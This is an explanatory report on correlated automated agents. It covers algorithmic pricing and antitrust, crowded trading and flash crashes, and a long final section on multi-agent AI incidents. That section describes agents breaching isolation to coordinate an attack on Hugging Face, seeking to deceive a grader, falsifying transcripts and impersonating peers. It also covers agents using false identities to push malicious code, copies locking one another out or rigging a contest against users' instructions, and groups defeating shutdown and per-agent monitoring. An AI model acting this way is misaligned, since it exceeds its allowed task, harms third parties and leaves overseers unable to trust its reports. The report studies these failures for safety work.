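Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain competition. High prices alone don't violate it. Two petrol station owners who watch each other's signs and charge the same price are usually acting lawfully, because each makes their own decision. This leaves a gap in the law when the sellers are AIs. The agents in Anthropic's first test left written evidence of an agreement, while those in its second left only matching prices.

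In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a company they each deal with (the hub), such as a common supplier. Separate contracts with the same supplier aren't normally enough to prove a conspiracy, since many competitors buy the same accounting software. A plaintiff generally also has to show that the competitors had an understanding with one another, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel.

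The leading recent example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage made separate agreements with competing landlords, collected confidential data from them, including new leases and renewal offers, and used each landlord's data to recommend rents to the others. The government alleged that these were agreements to share sensitive information and align prices, and that RealPage and the landlords knew the software was designed to align prices.

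Two shops that happen to use copies of one model share only a pricing method. RealPage's software gave landlords a shared method and also let each landlord's private data influence its competitors' rents, much as a message between them would. The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

The settlement filed in November 2025 restricts these links. RealPage generally may not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and an independent monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

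The experiment by Keppo and colleagues gives this approach some support, because prices fell when one seller could no longer see the other's past prices. But that seller lost all access to those prices, whereas RealPage can still use public ones.

### Where the cases and laws stand

A judge has since approved the federal settlement, according to the local broadcaster WSOC-TV. In October 2026, a Tennessee court also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in the renters' lawsuits (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

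Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to pursue RealPage despite the federal settlement. In the Tennessee court, the attorneys general of four other states and the District of Columbia may seek fines and court orders, but the renters' settlements bar them from making claims on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District has a separate case in its own court, where a judge cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date.

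California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers every industry. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, it defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The law covers even publicly available data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately prohibits coercing someone to adopt the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith of Davis Polk, describes the law as prohibiting the same conduct as before but lowering the standard for complaints.

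California's AB 325 only partly closes the legal gap for AI sellers. Two shops that each feed the other's public prices into copies of one language model could plausibly be using a common pricing algorithm as the law defines it, but they would not break its main prohibition without an agreement. Its rule on coercion would apply only if someone pressured them to accept a price.

New York's law is limited to housing but restricts the software more directly. It took effect on 15 December 2025 and prohibits landlords from setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function". On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked that provision. According to Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech and thought RealPage would probably win, but called it a "close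 call".

New York's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. If courts elsewhere adopt the same reasoning, states will have to show that restrictions on pricing recommendations are a reasonable fit with their goals, even when software generates the recommendations.

### The case that common tools lower prices

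The Real Deal (2025) reports that RealPage says its data have historically pushed rents down. But New York's attorney general argues that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow. Both are parties to the dispute, so their statements don't settle whether the algorithms raise rents.

A common tool can lower prices if sellers were charging too much by mistake. If both phone-case shops charge $7, a tool that moves them to the monopoly price of $5 raises their profits and saves their customers money. Landlords who misjudge demand could also keep rents too high and leave flats empty. A small landlord with little data of its own may benefit most from a shared tool, and the RealPage settlement lets such landlords use private data from properties in other areas.

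However, customers would be better off if the shops charged $3. A tool can lower prices by correcting mistakes and also raise them by weakening competition, so showing that it sometimes recommends a cut isn't a complete defence. If RealPage's software limits how far a rent can change at once, the settlement requires the same limit for increases and decreases, so the software can't make it harder to lower a rent than to raise it.

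## Trading programs that hold the same positions and sell together

Trading programs that own the same shares affect one another through the price. Every sale makes the remaining shares worth a little less, so one program's forced sale can force another to sell. This differs from the San Francisco power cut, where one stopped car didn't make another one fail.

### How a forced sale spreads

Investment funds often borrow to buy more shares than their own money would allow. A fund's leverage is the value of its holdings divided by its own money. Lenders usually set a maximum leverage, and a fund that exceeds it has to sell shares to repay part of the loan.

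Suppose ten identical funds each hold 1 million shares of the same company at $100. Each has $25 million of its own money and $75 million of debt, so its leverage is 4, the most its lenders allow. Every million shares sold lowers the price by $3.

1. One fund loses money in an unrelated market and has to sell all its shares. The price falls to $97.
2. Each of the other nine now has shares worth $97 million and still owes $75 million. Its own money has shrunk to $22 million, which supports only $88 million of shares, so it sells $9 million worth.
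3. Together the nine funds sell about 835,000 shares, and the price falls to $94.49.
4. That fall puts them over the limit again. They sell another 649,000 shares, the price falls to $92.55, and the process repeats.

If each round's sales go through at the price that triggered them, the price settles at about $88.30. The original sale lowered the price by 3%, which would have cost each remaining fund 12% of its own money. The further sales raise that loss to about 40%.

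In general, if n funds each hold q shares with leverage L, and each share sold lowers the price P by b, then each fall leads to another that is about

n(L − 1)qb/P

times as large. In the example this ratio starts at 0.84 and declines as the funds sell. If only one other fund held the shares, the ratio would be 0.09 and the price would settle near $96.70. With ten funds and a leverage of 5, it would start at 1.11, so the second fall would be larger than the first.

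Nothing has happened to the company, so investors without debts may buy the shares and push the price back to $100. But the nine funds sold about a third of their shares as the price fell. Each would end with about $22.9 million of its own money, whereas a fund that had been able to keep all its shares would be back to $25 million.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something similar seems to have happened to quantitative hedge funds, which use computer models to choose investments. Many of them bought some shares and sold others short, meaning they borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. This protects a fund against movements of the whole market, but not against another fund quickly closing the same positions.

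In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds reported month-to-date losses of 5 to 30% (Khandani and Lo, 2007, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*). The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that large should practically never happen, so it is more likely that the risk models left something out.

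The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The right-hand column below assumes $8 of positions, half bought and half sold short, for every dollar of the fund's own money.

| August 2007 | Without added leverage | With 8:1 leverage |
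|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A leveraged fund that kept its positions at the same size throughout the week would have lost only 1.72%. A fund that cut its positions on Wednesday or Thursday would have missed part of Friday's recovery.

Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or trading desk sold its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on credit investments, and that the resulting price changes led others to reduce their positions too. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general sell-off of shares can't explain the early losses. The rebound also suggests that selling pressure, rather than news about the companies, had moved the prices. Khandani and Lo call these hypotheses tentative. In a second paper with the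 same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the main sale to the morning of Monday 6 August. They also thought it likely that market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, contributed by temporarily withdrawing capital, starting on 8 August.

The funds' methods had a lot in common, although they were not running copies of one policy. Their models learned from the same historical prices, and many managers used the same commercial risk software. Competition also pushed them to borrow more. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007, so a fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what 2:1 had earned in 1998. It came through the hedge fund crisis of August 1998 almost unharmed, which fits the view that crowding and debt had made it fragile by 2007.

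### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, S&P 500 futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Staff at the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their report at length.

According to the regulators, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at one point they traded over 27,000 contracts within seconds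 while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

A rule based on volume works badly in such conditions. Trading volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program that sells a fixed share of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast, even if most of the volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45 p.m., the orders waiting to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

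The cause is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the mutual fund's sale was not the cause.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that these orders had put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price and contributed to the conditions for the crash of 6 May 2010. Sarao later admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC (2016). His admission doesn't show how much the manipulation contributed to the crash, and some researchers think it highly unlikely that his orders caused it.

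Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Traders normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged between markets were also the first to crash.

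On any of these accounts, the 2010 flash crash is weak evidence about copies of one AI, because the trading programs followed different rules. Shared prices and trading volumes were enough to make one program's trades another's input.

### One old server at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, ran a fleet in the strict sense, because the eight servers it used to send orders to the market were all meant to run the same code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened when one server ran different code.

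In July 2012 a technician at Knight installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. That function had originally relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 engineers moved the counter and didn't retest the function.

On 1 August, customer orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started the old function, whose check for when to stop no longer worked. The function sent millions of orders into the market in response to 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought or sold 397 million shares in 154 companies, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

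Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left all eight running the same faulty code. Going back to the previous version is a natural response when an update goes wrong, but it is dangerous if nobody knows which version contains the error.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under a rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

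### Language models as traders

Funds that build their own models may still differ in their data, methods and goals. Some of those differences could disappear if the funds hand trading decisions to a few widely used language models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly such models trade.

The researchers gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so agreement on that is not a concern. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap and subtracted that response from its trades. They then measured how closely the remainders were correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

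Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001) or by a public ranking of chatbots (p = 0.001). Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The average correlation was high enough that even a very large group of such models would vary about as much as two independent traders.

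The result for capability agrees with what Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. The result for companies is much less certain. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they contain less independent evidence than the p-values suggest. The researchers did not compare two copies of one model, which should be the most alike.

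Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share for 100 rounds to see how correlated trading affects prices. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price moved in proportion to net orders, as in the ten-fund example.

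When the copies had a reasonably accurate estimate of the share's value, the price tracked that value more closely as the number of copies increased. In markets with no noise traders, the average error was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most heavily whenever it saw a gap between price and value.

The researchers then added eight comments to every copy's context in every round, all falsely claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. When the comments were neutral, every order had pushed the price towards the true value, but now only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. The copies' mistakes no longer cancelled out, so the errors rose to between five and seven times those of a market with only noise traders, who trade at random.

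This was a severe test because the comments were unanimous and included instructions to trade on the lower figure. Real traders see conflicting opinions and can check them. The simulation also had no lenders who could force a trader to sell, so it shows how copies might start a price fall but not how debt would make it worse.

Trading programs can also learn to restrain their trading together. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated informed traders that used Q-learning, the method used in the older experiments on price-setting sellers. Without communicating, the traders learned to act on their information less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. In some markets, they punished a rival that traded too much. In others, they all wrongly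 learned from a run of bad luck that aggressive trading was unprofitable.

### What the authorities fear

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor such risks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body, for the concern that similar models could make firms' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise. None of these warnings documents a crash caused by a shared language model.

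### What market safeguards do

A trading halt gives potential buyers more time. If the exchange in the ten-fund example paused trading at $97, the nine funds would still have to sell 835,000 shares, but investors without debts could use the pause to decide whether to buy. In 2010 the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, each followed by an auction that matches everyone's orders at the same time.

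But the pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades that afternoon were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Within weeks the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for single shares. A halt triggered by a falling index would not have helped the quantitative funds in 2007, because the index rose on the first two days of their losses.

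Position limits cap what each trader may hold, but not what all traders hold together. If each of the ten funds held half as many shares, with half the debt, one fund's forced sale would lower the price to about $97.50 instead of $88.30. But if the limit led ten more identical funds to buy the other half, the first ratio would be 0.87, slightly higher than without the limit.

A kill switch, which disconnects a malfunctioning program, would have prevented most of Knight's losses. The rule Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be duplicates. Disconnecting is less useful for a fund with too much debt, because the fund still holds shares it can't afford. If many firms' programs disconnect after the same loss, there are also fewer buyers just when they are needed.

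Testing one firm at a time misses this danger. Each fund in the example could show a regulator that it reduces its debt promptly after a loss. The problem would appear only in a test that gave all ten funds the same price fall and added up their orders. The Bank of England has run this kind of exercise, asking about 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same market shock. Ross and colleagues propose measuring how correlated AI models are across firms, and suggest that regulators might require firms to disclose which models they use.

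### Safeguards for cars and software agents

Some of these safeguards would be easy to adapt. A computer service can refuse repeated requests, much as a broker blocks duplicate orders. This would have helped when Anthropic's agents flooded a shared system with requests for job slots. A city could limit how many robotaxis run the same policy, although it would face the same difficulty as with position limits if several companies' policies behaved alike. Companies could also test their driving software together in one simulator.

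Fleets of cars or software agents have no close counterpart to a trading halt. An exchange can stop all trading in a contract because every order for it passes through the exchange, while cars and software agents from different companies act through streets and services that no single operator controls. Stopping is also safer in a market, where an order that is held back does nothing. A robotaxi that stops in traffic blocks the road, and a software agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's files may leave them in two places.

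## Language-model agents that cooperate without being asked

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had asked them to work together or chosen the target.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how the agents came to act together in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

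### How the group formed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each with its own task, score and limited budget. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were impossible. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that the flaw in its task could never produce the required result. It had noticed other agents fetching software from the same internal service, so it left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by six hours the totals had reached 76 agents and 1,953 messages.

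Being so alike probably helped the agents cooperate. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of the missing context. Similar agents also had the same idea separately. PHASEONE10841 did not know that others had started a smaller message board about five hours earlier.

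The agents also shared a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer that the test would accept for any task, but they inferred from a paper about the test that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had installed no such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

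### One coordinator and many conventions

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and many of those agents passed on parts of the work. While it was active, the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

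This coordinator was just another copy posting on the board, and it had no power to enforce its assignments. Other large coordinators became active as the attack grew.

The agents developed conventions to avoid interfering with one another. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposed step and STOP to call for a halt. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent.

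The conventions didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and took the lack of replies as permission. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking signatures. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

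Some conventions arose more than once. The first agent to create a personal mailbox on the board never received a message there. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list had become too long, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Others copied it, and by the end of 13 July agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

Language models can also settle on a convention without a coordinator or a public board. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded both if they chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group. Each group still converged on a single name. The groups settled on some names more often than others even when individual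 agents had shown no preference between them, so testing one agent would not have revealed the group's bias. A small number of agents that always used a different name could also get the rest to switch to it.

### Which agents risked their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. One kind could reveal something about the grader only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could not benefit from the result. Others could break the program an agent needed for its own task. The group therefore had to decide which copies would bear the risk, a form of harm allocation.

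The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured agents that had already seen an improperly obtained answer. The group called these agents "poisoned" because it believed the grader would fail them anyway.

One such agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, saying that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against the value to the group and wrote, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." Its reasoning suggests that it went ahead, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

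The recruiters' argument resembles the rule of minimising total harm. Suppose an agent has a chance s of passing its own task, and an experiment would certainly end that agent's run but raise each of n other agents' chances of passing by g. Running the experiment changes the expected number of passes by ng − s. With s = 5% and n = 500, the experiment is worthwhile if g is more than 0.01 percentage points.

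In July, the recruiters were probably wrong about both s and g. The "poisoned" agents already had answers that would have passed, so s was close to 100% for those that could still submit. By 13 July the group had found no general way to deceive the check it imagined, so the sacrifices had produced information but had not led to any known passes. Copies that share a false belief can agree on who should bear a loss and still make a bad decision.

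The agent that first proposed reporting on the grader after submission was more cautious when its own turn came. Minutes before submitting, it removed an ambitious version of the experiment because it decided that version was too likely to make it fail.

Each agent had its own score, so this was a mixed-motive game, but many agents behaved as if they shared one payoff. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding and found few explicit trades. In a test, an agent that gives up its run loses only a score. If the agents had been working for different customers, one customer's job would have failed so that other customers' agents could learn something.

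### Why the agents joined the attack

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that private data at the company would show how the grader worked. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. After another agent confirmed this, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%.

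That jump is good evidence of coordination as well as correlation, because the agents changed their behavior in response to one another's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
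| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

Most of these agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack would help with their tasks. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so the agents' shared goal and beliefs explain more of their participation than the coordinators' orders do. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and a model's written reasoning may omit some of what influenced its action.

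Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

The agents occasionally restrained one another. When one asked for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. Both seem to have accepted much more serious conduct elsewhere, so the veto shows that the group could enforce a limit, but not that it chose sensible ones.

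### How much the inquiry could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the text.

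A bigger weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did much of the analysis. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Its analysis might have made the agents look better behaved, or the group more impressive, than they really were. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a paper on that year's agent incidents, therefore treats the account as partial evidence that may be biased in either direction.

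Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. The number of messages and the spread of the attack are therefore better established than the explanations of why particular agents acted. The inquiry also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, and the main source on that is OpenAI's own report.

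### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their original goal. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

Agents rarely gave up, and they became more likely to join the board as OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. These two causes overlap, because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep working until its budget runs out.

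The third cause was training. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among a few subagents and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. The company believes some models generalised from this and learned to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

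This training may also explain why agents set up new message boards after the first ones were deleted. Agents had left notes for one another in the software service since May. After they overloaded it in early July, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were using new boards on 8 July. The research model had been in training while the earlier boards existed, so its copies could have kept the habit of leaving notes after the messages were gone.

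OpenAI also notes that it had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. The tests ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and used simpler standing instructions than OpenAI's products do. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, could cut the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.

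These results are preliminary, but a hundredfold reduction would be very large for a single agent. It may be less reassuring for a fleet. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 5% chance of breaking into such a system. The safeguards would reduce the expected number of break-ins from 500 to five, but if the agents acted independently, there would still be a 99% chance of at least one break-in. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough to redirect hundreds of others. The same safeguards should make other agents less likely to follow, so the safeguards' effect on a group could be larger or smaller than their effect on one agent.

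### Mythos 5 agents that left instructions for one another

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a looser form of cooperation in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

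In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

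This case shows that copies can cooperate across separate runs if one leaves something where others can reach it, and that models other than OpenAI's do this too. The cooperation was far more limited than in a group of 1,200 with a division of labour, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

Some of the causes were the same. AISI had switched off the developers' filters, and a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It couldn't determine to what extent they understood that the people they contacted were real.

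### Copies with incompatible instructions

Copies that discover one another don't always cooperate. In the test mentioned earlier, Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program in different languages, without telling any of them about the others. It ran the test 120 times with each of several Claude models, and each run lasted up to four hours.

The instances quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs and locked one another out of the machine. As copies, each would have done exactly what the others were doing if given their instructions, but the instances often failed to use this to work out what the others wanted.

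Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended: force (one instance locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce (all agreed) or no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

More capable models still sometimes used force. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the instances agreed on a truce only after one had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that greater capability also lets a model take forceful action sooner.

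A truce can also work against a user. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. In one run, the instance working in Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two instances abandoned their users' instructions. In many truces the instances asked a person to step in, which is safer because the copies have no authority to decide whose instructions should take priority.

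### What a group can do that one agent can't

Cooperation doesn't always make agents more productive. Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged which were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone on parts of the code that Anthropic assigned to them.

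With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3.2 for the separate agents. But Anthropic had limited the separate agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's findings were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to need about the same number of tokens per flaw.

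The group could also choose where to look, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of communicating from the benefit of choosing. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, which is a good reason to use both methods.

Work in which agents depend on one another is harder to coordinate. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, agents running the two oldest models proposed hundreds of changes but completed few. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed more, mainly by working in separate files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with much shared work.

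The July group had a clearer advantage in learning what happens after an agent submits. A single agent can't learn this, but one recruit's experiment sent the others part of the command that started the grader. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones alone. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson adds that speed matters more in a real attack than in a search for flaws, because many agents can act before the defenders respond.

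### Whether safety carries over from one agent to a group

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often fails to carry over from agents to the groups they form. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, or be capable of something dangerous that no member could do alone.

One such property is corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction or shutdown. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can be corrigible individually but not collectively. For example, each of 100 agents might stop when an operator tells it to, but also restart any other agent it finds stopped. An operator who stops them one at a time may then never finish, even though every agent obeys.

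Monitoring can fail in a similar way. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group split the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to different Claude agents. Makins and colleagues found that monitoring each agent separately fails against this method. Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

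This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a group is safe because each member passed its tests, but it doesn't show that groups are usually worse than their members. The vetoed e-mail and the Mythos 5 truces show that agents can also restrain one another or settle a conflict.

The July incident is weaker evidence that a group corrupts its members than the participation rate of over 90% suggests. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not typical of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. Their peers' example may have made them bolder, or given them an excuse for something they were already inclined to do. There was no comparison group of agents that had the same tasks but no board.

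A group can also go wrong without any persuasion, if one feature of a widely used website or code library triggers bad behaviour in every copy that encounters it. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this danger, and recommends monitoring a group with a different model from the one its agents run on, ideally from a different family. That should help, although models from different companies also share many errors.

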